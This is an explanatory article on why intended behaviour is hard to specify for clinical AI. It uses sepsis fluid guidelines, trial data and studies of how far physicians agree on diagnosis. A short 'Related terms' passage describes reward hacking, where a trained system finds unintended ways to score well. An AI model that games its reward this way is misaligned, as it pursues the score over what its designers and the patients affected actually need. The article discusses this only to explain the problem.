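# The semantic gap in clinical AI: why intended behaviour is hard to specify in medicine

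## What is the semantic gap?

In safety engineering, the semantic gap is the difference between what people intend a system to do and the explicit specification they build it from. The specification may be a set of rules, a numerical score, a collection of labelled examples or a page of instructions. The intention is mostly unwritten, and people have never put some of it into words. Engineers first worried about this gap in automated cars. It is now a problem in medicine too, because software that learns from data has begun to recommend treatment as well as measure and record.

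Some hospital tasks are much easier to specify than others. An infusion pump pushes fluid or a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. ECRI, a US organisation that evaluates medical equipment, asks that a general-purpose pump accept settings from 0.1 to at least 999 millilitres an hour. An engineer can build a pump to that requirement and a tester can check it. A doctor handing over a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing might instead say "resuscitate this patient well". A colleague would understand at once, but neither of them could write the instruction out in full, because the right amount of fluid depends on the patient's heart, lungs and kidneys, on how the patient responded to the last litre, and on things that neither doctor would think to mention until they saw them.

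### From cars to the bedside

Bergenhem, Johansson and colleagues described an "increasing semantic gap" in car engineering in their 2015 paper, *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles*. Carmakers follow an international safety standard, ISO 26262, and must argue in each phase of its lifecycle that their safety requirements are correct and complete. Bergenhem and colleagues pointed out that this gets harder when the task is partly implicit, as it is for a self-driving car. They recommended adding steps of refinement between the broad goal and the detailed requirement, and amending the standard.

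Driving rules illustrate what "partly implicit" means. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) notes that the UK Highway Code tells a driver who has just overtaken to return to the left as soon as possible but not to "cut in". Learner drivers pick up the meaning from an instructor, over many special cases. A machine needs a distance or a time, but the Code doesn't specify either.

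Clinical AI inherited its definition of the semantic gap from *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, published online in 2019 and in print in 2020). The paper defines it as the gap between intended and specified functionality, which arises when "implicit and ambiguous intentions on the system are more diverse than" the explicit, concrete specification. A specification can therefore be correct in every line and still cover fewer situations and fewer nuances than the people behind it had in mind. The paper, whose six authors included a Bosch engineer and Tom Lawton of the Bradford Royal Infirmary, works through the cases of highly automated driving and the AI Clinician, a research system that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis. It also describes a responsibility gap, which concerns who deserves the blame for harm, and a liability gap, which concerns who pays for it.

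The term then passed into engineering guidance. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) use it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, in a note saying that it is very hard to formalise a credible, "let alone complete", set of concrete safety requirements. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022) applied that guidance to the AI Clinician. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) kept the 2019 definition and linked it to what they call specification uncertainty, which includes doubt about what counts as acceptably safe behaviour. In October 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* still listed a "persistent" specification bottleneck as its first challenge. Its example was "maintain a safe distance", which has no precise meaning until someone specifies the circumstances.

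### Three root causes

Burton and colleagues trace the gap to an unpredictable operating context, an unpredictable system, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system.

The operating context is everything the system works among, including patients, staff, equipment and local habits. Nobody can describe it fully at design time because it is complicated and keeps changing. In sepsis care, for example, new treatments, bacteria and viruses appear, and patients arrive having had different care beforehand. The bedside nurse controls the drip and has some authority over it, so the patient may not receive exactly what the doctor advised. Hawkins and colleagues point out that models predicting deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care are highly sensitive to a hospital's admission criteria, which change with how full the unit is. A model built on one hospital's records therefore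 reflects that hospital's bed shortage, and its developer probably won't notice.

The system itself is also hard to predict. It has incomplete information about its surroundings, and it may have to adapt as its users' intentions change, with effects its designers cannot fully foresee. The AI Clinician, for instance, uses the patient's present state and ignores how the patient reached it. Burton and colleagues observe that human clinicians tend to change a septic patient's treatment little from one hour to the next, and that this inertia may be beneficial. A system with no memory won't have this inertia unless somebody programs it in. The requirement is easy to miss when software takes over the doctor's job, because hardly anyone would think to tell a human doctor not to vary the dose sharply for no reason.

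The semantic gap also arises when decisions pass from clinicians to software. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, explain that developers used to define the critical functions of pumps, pacemakers and surgical robots tightly, so that the software would behave predictably and qualified clinicians would do the interpreting. If an instruction did not fit the patient, the clinician could depart from it. When software takes over the interpreting, somebody has to anticipate those departures and write them down. This includes judgements of risk. Hawkins and colleagues remark that society may accept leaving an accountable professional to interpret a loosely worded safety threshold, but that with machine learning, developers and domain experts will probably have to settle its meaning during design, before there is a particular patient to consider.

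The transfer of decisions seems to be the decisive cause of the three. An infusion pump sits on the same chaotic ward as the AI Clinician, but its semantic gap is small because it decides almost nothing. The ward's disorder complicates the specification only when the system has to interpret it.

### Requirements, specifications and the facts between them

In the 1990s, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out a precise account of such failures in requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is for. Zave sums up their conclusion by saying that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing". A customer wants something to become true in the world, and what happens inside the machine matters only as a means to that end.

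Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates three descriptions:

- **R**, the requirement: a condition in the world that the customer wants the machine to bring about.
- **E**, the domain knowledge: facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does.
- **S**, the specification: what the machine must do, in terms only of the events and states it shares with the world, such as its sensor readings and its switches.

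The three have to fit together like this:

E, S ⊢ R

The symbol in the middle means "entails". The requirement must follow logically from the domain knowledge and the specification, without any further facts about the world. University courses still teach this formula. For example, *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) teaches it as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula".

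Jackson's own example is a lift. The customer wants the car to come to the right floor, but the machine has no direct access to the car's position. It can only switch a motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. So the specification can simply tell the machine to run the motor upwards until the sensor comes on, then switch it off. The car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, and the requirement follows from the specification and the facts about the lift.

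A hypothetical clinical version is a device that infuses fluid into patients with low blood pressure. Doctors track mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg).

- R: the patient's MAP reaches at least 65 mm Hg.
- E: the monitor reads MAP correctly, and enough fluid will raise it to 65.
- S: while the monitor reads below 65, run in fluid; at 65, stop.

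This works on paper, but a false domain assumption can make it fail. In some patients with severe sepsis, fluid alone cannot raise the blood pressure. The device keeps giving fluid, as its specification requires, and the pressure stays low. Jackson describes failures of this kind, in which the hardware performs correctly and the software satisfies its specification, but the results "may be disastrous".

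The device can also fail because nobody stated a requirement. Suppose fluid does work for a patient. The pressure reaches 65, the device stops, and every line of E, S and R is true, but the patient's lungs are filling with fluid. Everyone involved wanted to avoid this, although nobody wrote it into R. This kind of failure is worse because checking the three descriptions against one another can't reveal it. The deduction is valid, so someone has to compare R with what people actually want, which is not a matter of logic.

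Adding "without overloading the patient" to R is not enough, because S can refer only to things the machine can sense. Jackson's lift has the same problem when a passenger asks for the fifth floor and gets out at the third. "Cancel that passenger's request" is easy to formalise, but no machine can satisfy it with ordinary lift equipment, which cannot identify who got out. Similarly, as Habli and colleagues point out, staff cannot record some fluid losses electronically, so a system that works from the record may recommend more fluid when a clinician can see that the patient is already waterlogged.

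Jackson also warns that any general statement about the world outside the machine may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Engineers designing a lift can list the exceptions that matter, but clinicians keep encountering new ones.

### Why machine learning moves the problem

If nobody can write down what good treatment is, it seems that a machine learning system could learn it from examples instead. Hawkins and colleagues note that developers often regard the requirements as already encoded in the data, and that this vagueness is part of machine learning's appeal.

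Burton and colleagues answer that there is "no free lunch", because developers who avoid writing the behaviour down must still demonstrate that the learned behaviour meets the intent, which is also difficult. To do so, they need something to compare the behaviour with, such as a test set, a pass mark or a reviewer with a checklist. Each of these makes part of the intent explicit, so developers end up writing at the testing stage much of what they had hoped to skip at the design stage.

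AMLAS gives the example of a car's vision component that must "identify" pedestrians near a crossing "in their correct position". To make that testable, the guidance requires that the box the software draws around a pedestrian be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole person. Somebody had to choose the 10%, just as somebody has to choose acceptable rates of missed cancers and false alarms for a system that screens X-rays for cancer. Counting errors is not enough, because misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than misreading it as 30, yet each counts as one error.

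Learned behaviour is also hard to inspect. In ordinary code, a reviewer can read the line that tells the machine to do Y if X happens. Burton and colleagues describe a network that gives an 83% probability of a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives 26% for a person and 67% for a road sign. No line of code contains the mistake, and a tester who checked only the earlier frame would have passed the network.

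Examples can also leave things out unintentionally. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a model to detect acute kidney failure using training data in which 93.6% of the patients were male, though the developers presumably intended it to work for women too. Hawkins and colleagues argue that the developers should have included a balance of the sexes in their data requirements. The problem is worse for rare events such as safety incidents, because developers need examples of these most but the records contain few.

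### Is this only ordinary incompleteness?

A software engineer could fairly object that none of this is new. Requirements for large systems have always been incomplete, and engineers have ways of coping with that.

Researchers who use the term concede much of this. Burton and colleagues say that matching a specification to its intent is "to some extent" already a general problem for complex systems, and they list systematic capture and review of requirements, and field tests, as the usual remedies. Hawkins and colleagues make the same concession and mention avionics and infusion pumps. Abeywickrama and colleagues write that these challenges are not specific to autonomous systems, although such systems make them worse. Even for the pump, not every requirement is as precise as the flow range. "Interrupt the flow as little as possible" is a reasonable requirement that gives no numerical limit.

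The objection is right that this is not a new kind of problem, but the old remedies may not be enough. They assume either that a narrow operating domain limits what the specification leaves out, or that a person can make up for what is missing. Both assumptions are weaker when a system takes over clinical judgement. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) observes that engineers are used to fairly narrow domains, and that what is "obviously reasonable" to people in a given situation is very hard to turn into requirements. Interviewing experts helps less than one would hope, because expertise in healthcare has historically gone uncodified (Abeywickrama et al.), and experts may not know it in a form they can state.

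Burton and colleagues support their side with an argument and two case studies, but they do not measure how much wider the gap is for a learned system than for a pump. It is probably safest to treat the semantic gap as an old problem that has grown, by an unknown amount, because software now does work that people used to do.

### Related terms

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people want, describe a closely related problem called reward misspecification. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score, which is set by a reward function. The reward is misspecified when a high score doesn't always mean a good result. "Reward hacking" occurs when the system finds ways to score well that its designers never wanted, and Burton and colleagues list it among the technical limits that contribute to the semantic gap.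 Reward misspecification is the form the gap takes when the specification is a reward. It is more dangerous than a flaw in a fixed rule, which does harm when a patient's case happens to expose it, because training steers the system towards any flaw that raises its score. The gap can also arise without maximisation, as it did in the fluid device above, which did not maximise anything.

The phrase "semantic gap" also has an unrelated, well-established use in image retrieval, where it means the distance between what a computer extracts from a picture, such as colours and textures, and what a person sees in it. Woodlief's *Bridging the Semantic Gap between Autonomous Vehicle Requirements and Complex Sensor Data* uses it for the distance between a car's written requirements and its raw sensor data.

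### A short primer on sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection. The infection may start in the lungs, gut or urinary tract, and the body's uncontrolled response then injures organs that the infection may never have reached. Blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure drops, and the kidneys, brain and other organs get too little blood. Burton and colleagues associate sepsis with at least 1 in 20 deaths in England. They also note that sepsis is hard to define, and that earlier, broader definitions could have led to almost every hospital patient being labelled septic. The current definition, Sepsis-3, is narrower.

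Doctors give antibiotics quickly to treat the infection. To restore blood pressure, they mainly use intravenous fluid, which refills the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs that raise the pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. When fluid alone cannot maintain the pressure and the patient needs vasopressors, the condition is septic shock, and more than 40% of patients with it die in hospital.

Habli and colleagues (2020) describe how critical care teams traditionally treat shock. The team aims for a mean arterial pressure (MAP) above 65 mm Hg and gives fluid until it brings no further improvement, usually at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, or 2.1 litres for a 70-kilogram adult. If the shock persists, the team starts vasopressors. They add that a single pressure target was beginning to seem inappropriate.

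Too little or too much of either treatment can harm the patient. Too little fluid leaves the organs short of blood, while excess fluid collects in the lungs and other tissues, and Burton and colleagues cite some evidence that large volumes increase deaths. Too little vasopressor leaves the pressure low, while too much strains the heart and can narrow the vessels until the fingers, toes or gut lose their blood supply. In the UK, patients on vasopressors also need a scarce intensive care or high-dependency bed. Since fluid and vasopressors both raise the pressure, two doctors can bring the same patient to 65 with different mixtures, and nobody can tell from the monitor which mixture was better for the patient.

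## What can be specified when experts disagree about treatment?

A developer who needs a rule for giving fluid would normally look one up in a clinical guideline. The best-known guideline on sepsis comes from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign. The Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) runs the campaign together with its European counterpart, the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM), according to ESICM's *The 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines have just been released* (2026). A panel of 69 people from 23 countries wrote the 2026 adult edition, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026). ESICM had published its own guideline on fluid volume a year earlier, and the two documents differ on how much fluid a patient should get first.

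### At least 30, or up to 30

Prescott and colleagues suggest giving at least 30 millilitres per kilogram (ml/kg) of crystalloid, a salt solution, in the first three hours. Their advice covers adults with septic shock and those whose organs are getting too little blood because of sepsis. Mekontso Dessap, AlShamsi and colleagues (2025), in *European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM) 2025 clinical practice guideline*, suggest giving up to 30 ml/kg in the "initial phase". If V is the volume in millilitres and w is the patient's weight in kilograms, a programmer would write:

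- Surviving Sepsis Campaign: V ≥ 30w
- ESICM: V ≤ 30w

For a 70-kilogram patient, 30w is 2,100 ml, so a program that has to satisfy both rules can give only that amount. It must reject 2,090 ml as too little and 2,110 ml as too much, although the two differ by about four teaspoons. Neither panel intends this, since both use 30 as a round figure and tell clinicians to adjust it.

The time limits differ too. ESICM's initial phase lasts until staff have set up monitoring of the circulation, typically one to six hours, according to a trade-press summary, *ESICM 2025 Guideline on Fluid Therapy in Adult Critically Ill Patients*. If the phase lasts six hours, a patient who has had 2.1 litres by the third hour can have no more until the sixth, however low their blood pressure falls. If it lasts one hour, the cap soon stops applying and the conflict disappears. So the program would also need to know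 when monitoring started.

If a developer instead accepted any volume that at least one panel allows, anything from no fluid to ten litres would be acceptable, because every volume is either at least 30w or at most 30w.

Clinicians don't find the conflict so stark. The June 2026 review *Fluids in sepsis* calls ESICM's advice "broadly concordant" with the campaign's, although *Precision fluid therapy in sepsis* (Araghi, 2026) contrasts the campaign's minimum with ESICM's maximum. At least six people helped write both guidelines. A doctor who treats 30 ml/kg as a starting estimate can follow either guideline in much the same way, but a program would have to treat the figure as a minimum under one and a maximum under the other.

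A difference in emphasis remains, since ESICM's wording makes it easier to give less than 30 ml/kg of fluid. Prescott and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and argue that most patients with low blood pressure and poor organ blood flow from sepsis benefit from 30 ml/kg or more, while harm generally comes from far larger volumes, such as 50 ml/kg.

### What the remarks require a system to know

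SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) attaches three remarks to its suggestion, advising clinicians to consider the patient's characteristics and context, reassess frequently, and calculate the volume from actual body weight, or from "adjusted or ideal" weight if the body mass index is above 30.

The formulas behind the remark about weight are simple, but a programmer has to choose one and accept a jump in the fluid volume where it takes effect. Ideal weight is calculated from height and sex, and adjusted weight adds back 40% of the difference between actual and ideal weight. The guideline's own table gives a man 1.9 metres tall 3.3 litres if he weighs 110 kilograms but 3.0 litres if he weighs 120, because the calculation switches to adjusted weight between the two. A strict reading of the remark would have switched the lighter man as well, since his body mass index is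 already 30.5. Ideal weight, which the remark also allows, would give the heavier man only about 2.5 litres. These differences matter little to a doctor who will look at the patient again after each bag of fluid.

The remark about context is much harder to specify, because it identifies something to consider but not what to do about it. Massimo Antonelli, who co-chaired the panel, gave heart failure as an example in SCCM's podcast *Key Updates for the 2026 Adult Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines* (2026) and advised using fluid challenges, which are small test doses. However, Prescott and colleagues also cite a retrospective study in which patients who did not get 30 ml/kg within three hours were more likely to die in hospital, including those with heart failure. The guideline therefore gives a developer no way to work out whether a patient with heart failure should get less fluid, or how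 much less.

Other considerations include where the infection started, whether the patient has been losing fluid, and what equipment the hospital has. Excess fluid is more dangerous where few patients can get breathing support, so the system needs facts about the hospital as well as the patient. It also needs an interval for "frequent" reassessment, and the panel does not give one.

### Strong and conditional recommendations

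The campaign's panel grades its recommendations as strong or conditional. A strong recommendation, worded "we recommend", applies to nearly everyone in the relevant situation. A conditional one, worded "we suggest", applies to most patients, but clinicians may rightly depart from it because of a patient's values, the clinical circumstances or the available resources. Hallie Prescott, the other co-chair, said on the SCCM podcast that, as a rule of thumb, clinicians should follow strong recommendations about 95% of the time and conditional ones perhaps two thirds of the time.

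Panels grade the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation, so a program cannot derive one grade from the other. For example, the campaign's panel strongly recommends antibiotics within about an hour for septic shock, despite very low-certainty evidence, because delay could be fatal. It recommends "balanced" salt solutions over ordinary saline only conditionally, although the evidence is of moderate certainty.

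The suggestion of at least 30 ml/kg is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence. By Prescott's rule of thumb, a program that applied it to everyone would depart from the panel's intention for about one patient in three. Applying it to a random two thirds of patients would get the proportion right but would not solve the problem, because the exceptions are supposed to be the patients who need something else. The panel has not specified who these patients are and lacks the evidence to do so.

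Prescott and colleagues warn that conditional recommendations are "less likely to be suitable for rigid performance metrics or enforcement". This warning also applies to software, because code that checks every patient against 30 ml/kg is a rigid metric, even if its developer describes the output as advice.

### "In our practice"

Where the evidence is weak or absent, the panel sometimes reports what its members do. Prescott and colleagues call these reports "in our practice" statements and say they are neither guidance nor an endorsement.

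One of them concerns how to give vasopressors. Doctors traditionally used a central line, a long tube into a large vein, because a vasopressor that leaks from a small vein can kill the surrounding tissue. But placing a central line takes time, so the panel conditionally suggests starting through a peripheral vein, usually in the arm. It adds that there is too little evidence to recommend a maximum dose or duration.

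Asked about their own practice, 86.6% of panellists said they use peripheral vasopressors at least sometimes. Those who do so have different time limits:

| Time limit | Share of panellists who use peripheral vasopressors |
|---|---|
| Only until a central line is in place | 12.1% |
| Up to 6 hours | 46.6% |
| Up to 24 hours | 13.8% |
| No set limit | 27.6% |

Six hours is the most popular answer, so a developer who needs a number might choose it. But only about 40% of the whole panel use that limit, and more than a quarter of those who use this route set no limit. Most also consider the dose and the position of the drip when deciding whether to switch to a central line, so their rule probably isn't a time limit alone.

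Percentages like these also don't show why experts differ. 69% of panellists never or almost never use methylene blue, a last-resort treatment for low blood pressure, while about 7% usually or almost always do. Prescott suggested on the SCCM podcast that this partly reflects which other drugs are available in different countries. A system that learned the majority's habit would follow it even in hospitals that don't have the drugs the majority uses instead.

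### What the trials found

Three large trials have compared giving less fluid with giving more. Araghi reports the death rates for the two earlier ones, CLASSIC and CLOVERS. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues published the third, ARISE FLUIDS, in June 2026 as *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock*.

| Trial | Patients enrolled | Deaths by day 90, less fluid | Deaths by day 90, more fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
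| CLASSIC (Europe, 2022) | 1,554 | 42.3% | 42.1% |
| CLOVERS (US, 2023) | 1,563 | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| ARISE FLUIDS (Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, 2026) | 1,000 | 16.4% | 14.4% |

CLOVERS enrolled patients with low blood pressure caused by sepsis. For 24 hours, one group received restricted fluid and earlier vasopressors, while the other received more fluid and later vasopressors. The investigators planned to recruit 2,320 patients, according to the ARISE FLUIDS protocol, *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, but stopped early because the trial was unlikely to show a difference. Patients had already received one to three litres before they enrolled, so CLOVERS tested treatment after the initial fluid and provides little evidence about the first 30 ml/kg.

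ARISE FLUIDS came closer to testing the initial volume. Peake and colleagues enrolled emergency department patients who had already received a median of 1.5 litres of fluid, or 18 ml/kg. In one group, doctors stopped resuscitation fluid and started vasopressors at once, but could give small extra doses of fluid if needed. In the other, they gave as much as another litre, then more as required, and added vasopressors later. Over the next 24 hours, the first group received a median of 1.1 litres and the second 2.2 litres.

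The median patient in each group spent 76 of the following 90 days alive and out of hospital. Deaths did not differ clearly either, though the results are compatible with anything from 15% fewer deaths to 54% more with early vasopressors. Fluid on the lungs affected 0.6% of the early-vasopressor group and 5.0% of the fluids group, but staff knew which treatment each patient was getting and may have reported this complication unevenly. More of the early-vasopressor group went to intensive care (76.5% against 67.8%).

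This is only limited support for ESICM's "up to". Adding the median volumes before and after enrolment gives a rough figure of 20 ml/kg for the early-vasopressor group about three hours after arrival. That is well below the campaign's minimum, and those patients did no worse on the main outcome. But the same sum gives only about 28 ml/kg for the fluids group, so the typical patient in neither group had reached 30 by then. One emergency physician who rated Peake and colleagues' paper for a McMaster University service objected that the fluids group did not get the 30 ml/kg in US government guidelines. For a 70-kilogram patient, the shortfall was around 140 ml, enough to miss the target but probably too little to matter clinically. Araghi makes a more serious criticism, that almost everyone in all three trials had substantial fluid before enrolment, so nobody has tested a truly low-volume strategy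 from the start.

### Which disagreements could more data settle?

Experts disagree partly because nobody has done the right study. Prescott and colleagues found no prospective trials comparing different initial volumes of fluid. They relied on observational studies, such as one of 612 US hospitals in which patients who got a moderate volume (about 4 litres) died less often than those who got much less or much more. Doctors choose the volume partly according to how ill a patient looks, so these comparisons may reflect how ill the patients were more than the effect of the fluid. A trial that randomised patients on arrival to different volumes could largely settle this.

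Studies of early vasopressors conflict. Two small single-centre trials suggested fewer short-term deaths, while CLOVERS found no difference. More data would help here too, if researchers measure the same thing. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a review from September 2026, includes studies that define "early" as within one, two or three hours, counted from triage, the onset of shock or the first dose of fluid. *Restrictive Versus Liberal Fluid Strategy for Initial Resuscitation in Sepsis*, a meta-analysis from March 2026, found less kidney and lung injury with restricted fluid but no overall difference in deaths in randomised trials, and concluded that the evidence was still insufficient.

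Patients also respond differently to fluid. Araghi distinguishes between whether fluid will make the heart pump more blood and whether the lungs and kidneys can tolerate it. He notes that at any given moment, fluid would not make the heart pump more in roughly half of unstable intensive care patients. A trial of two fixed strategies could find no average difference even if each helped some patients and harmed others. Peake and colleagues looked for differences in effect by age, sex, severity and source of infection, and found none that seemed meaningful.

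To fix this, researchers would have to test methods for deciding who gets fluid, rather than run more trials comparing less fluid with more. FRESH, a trial of 124 patients, tested a method based on measuring how much blood the heart pumped with each beat. Fewer of the patients treated this way needed kidney support (5.1% against 17.5%) or mechanical ventilation. However, the trial was small, and the eight trials that ESICM's panel reviewed found no significant difference in deaths when doctors tested patients' response to fluid. Even if a method worked, an AI system could use it only if it had the required measurement.

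Data cannot settle a difference in values. Suppose the ARISE FLUIDS results are exactly right, and early vasopressors prevent about four cases of fluid on the lungs per hundred patients but send about nine more patients to intensive care. A hospital with empty beds and one that is turning patients away could accept both numbers and choose differently. The trial's main outcome, days alive and out of hospital at day 90, also contains a value judgement, because a patient who dies by day 90 scores zero and so does one who survives but spends all 90 days in hospital. Peake and colleagues checked that scoring deaths as −1 made little difference to the result, but they still had to choose how to score them. In EVIS, a British trial of early vasopressors, the investigators changed the main outcome from deaths within 30 days to days alive and out of hospital at day 90.

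In Jackson's terms, most of these disagreements concern E, the facts about the world, and research can improve our knowledge of those facts. A disagreement over values concerns R, what people want to bring about. If the hospital doesn't decide R, the developer will have to.

### How a specification goes out of date

The campaign's guideline has kept the figure of 30 ml/kg through several editions, but the strength of the recommendation has changed. It was strong before 2021, according to *2023 Update on Sepsis and Septic Shock in Adult Patients* (2023). The 2021 panel downgraded it to weak, and the 2026 panel kept that grade but renamed it "conditional". The number in a program written from the 2016 edition would still match the current guideline. However, its developer would have coded an instruction meant for nearly every patient, while the panel now intends it for most patients, and checking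 the number would not reveal that difference.

Other advice has reversed. In 2021 the panel suggested albumin, a blood protein, for patients who had received large volumes of crystalloid. In 2026 it suggested crystalloid alone, with albumin for those patients only as an exception that "may be appropriate". The 2021 panel also suggested antifungal drugs for patients at high risk of fungal infection, before tests had confirmed one. Prescott explained on the SCCM podcast that trials had found no benefit even in high-risk patients, so the panel now suggests against the drugs except on a case-by-case basis. A system that still followed the 2021 advice would recommend treatments that the panel now suggests most patients should not have.

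Five years between editions is also long enough for new trials to report. Prescott and colleagues listed five trials of vasopressor timing that were still under way when they wrote. One of them, ARISE FLUIDS, appeared about two months after the guideline was issued in April. Another, EVIS, was still recruiting in August 2026, according to DataLookout's *Early Vasopressors in Sepsis*, which tracks the trial's registration. The panel also carried some 2021 statements into the new edition by vote, without reviewing the evidence again.

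The panel defines a conditional recommendation as one that further research may alter, so a developer who stores the grade, edition and date with each rule at least knows which rules to check first.

### Three ways to build the system

Two hours after arriving, a 70-kilogram patient with septic shock has had 1.5 litres of fluid but still has low blood pressure. A developer could handle the disagreement about treatment in at least three ways.

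The simplest option is to adopt one authority's guideline. A program that follows the campaign would recommend at least another 600 ml within the hour, while one that follows ESICM would allow 600 ml but not recommend any. Either program is easy to test, and the source of its advice is clear. But the developer has decided which panel is right, and a clinician who sees only the recommendation may not realise that there was a choice. Guidelines can also differ widely. A review of older ones, *Recommendations for fluid management of adults with sepsis in sub-Saharan Africa*, found initial advice ranging from two rapid doses of 500 ml (1 litre in total), from the English body NICE, to as much as 60 ml/kg in two hours (up to 4.2 litres for this patient), from the World Health Organization.

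Alternatively, the developer could encode a permitted range and have the program raise an alert only when a doctor goes outside it. The two guidelines cannot supply the range, since together they allow either a single volume or any volume. The ESICM panel found that clinicians in recent trials typically gave 20 to 35 ml/kg within three to six hours, which is 1.4 to 2.45 litres here. This patient is already within that range, so the program would raise no alert. That respects the clinician's judgement, but it treats every volume in the range as equally acceptable for every patient, including one with a failing heart. The limits would also come from common practice, and the evidence is especially thin at the lower limit. If the program has to recommend a dose, someone must still choose one from the range.

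The developer could also have the screen offer both more fluid and an early vasopressor, with the ARISE FLUIDS figures for fluid on the lungs, intensive care admission and death beside each. This design is closest to the conclusion of Peter Jones, who led the trial in New Zealand. He says in MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors* that clinicians can use either approach, depending on the patient and circumstances. The clinician chooses the treatment, but the developer still decides which options appear, which comes first and which outcomes the screen shows. Reading the screen also takes time when a patient in shock needs treatment.

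The grades offer a sensible way to combine these designs. A developer can turn a strong recommendation backed by high-certainty evidence, such as the one against using starch solutions for resuscitation, into a fixed warning. For initial fluid, where the recommendation is conditional and the panels differ, presenting the options seems the most faithful choice. But Azevedo, Myatra and Hammond (2026), three members of the campaign's panel, acknowledge in *Using the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines in Practice* that the guideline rests mostly on low-quality evidence. A program that laid out the options behind every recommendation based on such evidence would constantly interrupt its users, so its developer also has to choose which disagreements a clinician sees.

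## Can clinicians' judgements and habits serve as the specification?

A developer who can't write a rule for treating sepsis could instead have the system copy good clinicians. Clinicians' judgements, such as whether a patient had sepsis, can serve as labels, the answers that a system learns to reproduce. Their actions can serve as demonstrations of treatment. Either way, the specification amounts to "do what clinicians do", which is usable only if clinicians mostly do the same thing or the system can infer why they differ.

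### Ninety-four doctors, five patients

*Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable* (2016) measured how far specialists agree on the diagnosis. Rhee, Kadri and colleagues sent five written cases to about 575 physicians, and 94 completed the survey, most of them intensive care specialists at US academic hospitals. Each case described the whole hospital stay, so respondents knew how the illness had developed.

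Respondents used the definitions of the time to put each patient into one of five categories: SIRS (a set of signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, that can occur without infection), sepsis, severe sepsis (sepsis with organ dysfunction, roughly what doctors now call sepsis), septic shock, or "none of the above".

In Case E, a control, the patient had bacteria in the blood, went into shock and died of multiple organ failure. Of the 94 physicians, 90 diagnosed septic shock. They disagreed more about the other cases. The patient in Case A had a history of heart failure and developed suspected pneumonia, shock and respiratory failure. About 34% of respondents diagnosed septic shock, 30% chose "none of the above", and the rest chose something in between. Across the five cases, 17% of respondents found severe sepsis or septic shock in only one patient, and 3% found it in all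 five.

To summarise the agreement, Rhee and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of doctors who give a case the same answer, averaged over the cases. Pₑ is the share of pairs that would agree if every doctor answered at random, choosing each answer as often as the whole group did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

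The calculation is easiest for a yes-or-no question: did the patient have severe sepsis or septic shock? The published percentages imply these counts:

| Case | Yes | No | Pairs of doctors who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: suspected pneumonia, heart failure, shock | 46 | 48 | 49.5% |
| B: kidney infection, kidney injury | 46 | 48 | 49.5% |
| C: colitis, low blood pressure | 34 | 60 | 53.3% |
| D: flare-up of chronic lung disease, on a ventilator | 29 | 65 | 56.9% |
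| E: control | 93 | 1 | 97.9% |

For case A, 94 doctors make 4,371 possible pairs. Both doctors said yes in 1,035 pairs and no in 1,128, so 49.5% of pairs agreed. The average agreement over the five cases is P = 0.6141. Doctors said yes in 248 of 470 answers, or 52.8%, so two random answers would match with probability Pₑ = 0.528² + 0.472², or about 0.5015. Kappa is (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = 0.1126 / 0.4985, or 0.23.

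That matches the figure Rhee and colleagues report. For all five categories they found a kappa of 0.29, and they count anything below 0.40 as poor. Without the control case, the five-category kappa drops to 0.11. On the yes-or-no question, the same calculation for cases A to D gives about 0.02, which is practically chance.

Confidence didn't help. Among the 45 respondents who felt strongly confident in using the definitions, kappa was 0.28.

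These numbers depend heavily on the choice of cases. Kappa will always be low for four patients who each divide the profession, and it would be high for a ward full of patients like case E. The survey also used only five cases, and only about one in six of the physicians who received it completed it. Still, respondents rated the cases very or extremely realistic about three quarters of the time. The current definition, Sepsis-3, came out in the same year, but Rhee and colleagues point out that it still leaves clinicians to judge whether there is an infection and whether the infection caused the organ dysfunction, and their respondents disagreed about both.

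Physicians agree more when they assess real patients. *Physician agreement on the diagnosis of sepsis in the intensive care unit* (Lopansri, Miller and colleagues, 2019) studied 249 patients at seven US hospitals. Within a day of admission, the attending physician and an investigator who was not treating the patient each gave a first opinion. Investigators reviewed the records again at discharge, and a panel of three outside experts then gave its own opinion. The possible classifications were sepsis, SIRS without infection, and indeterminate.

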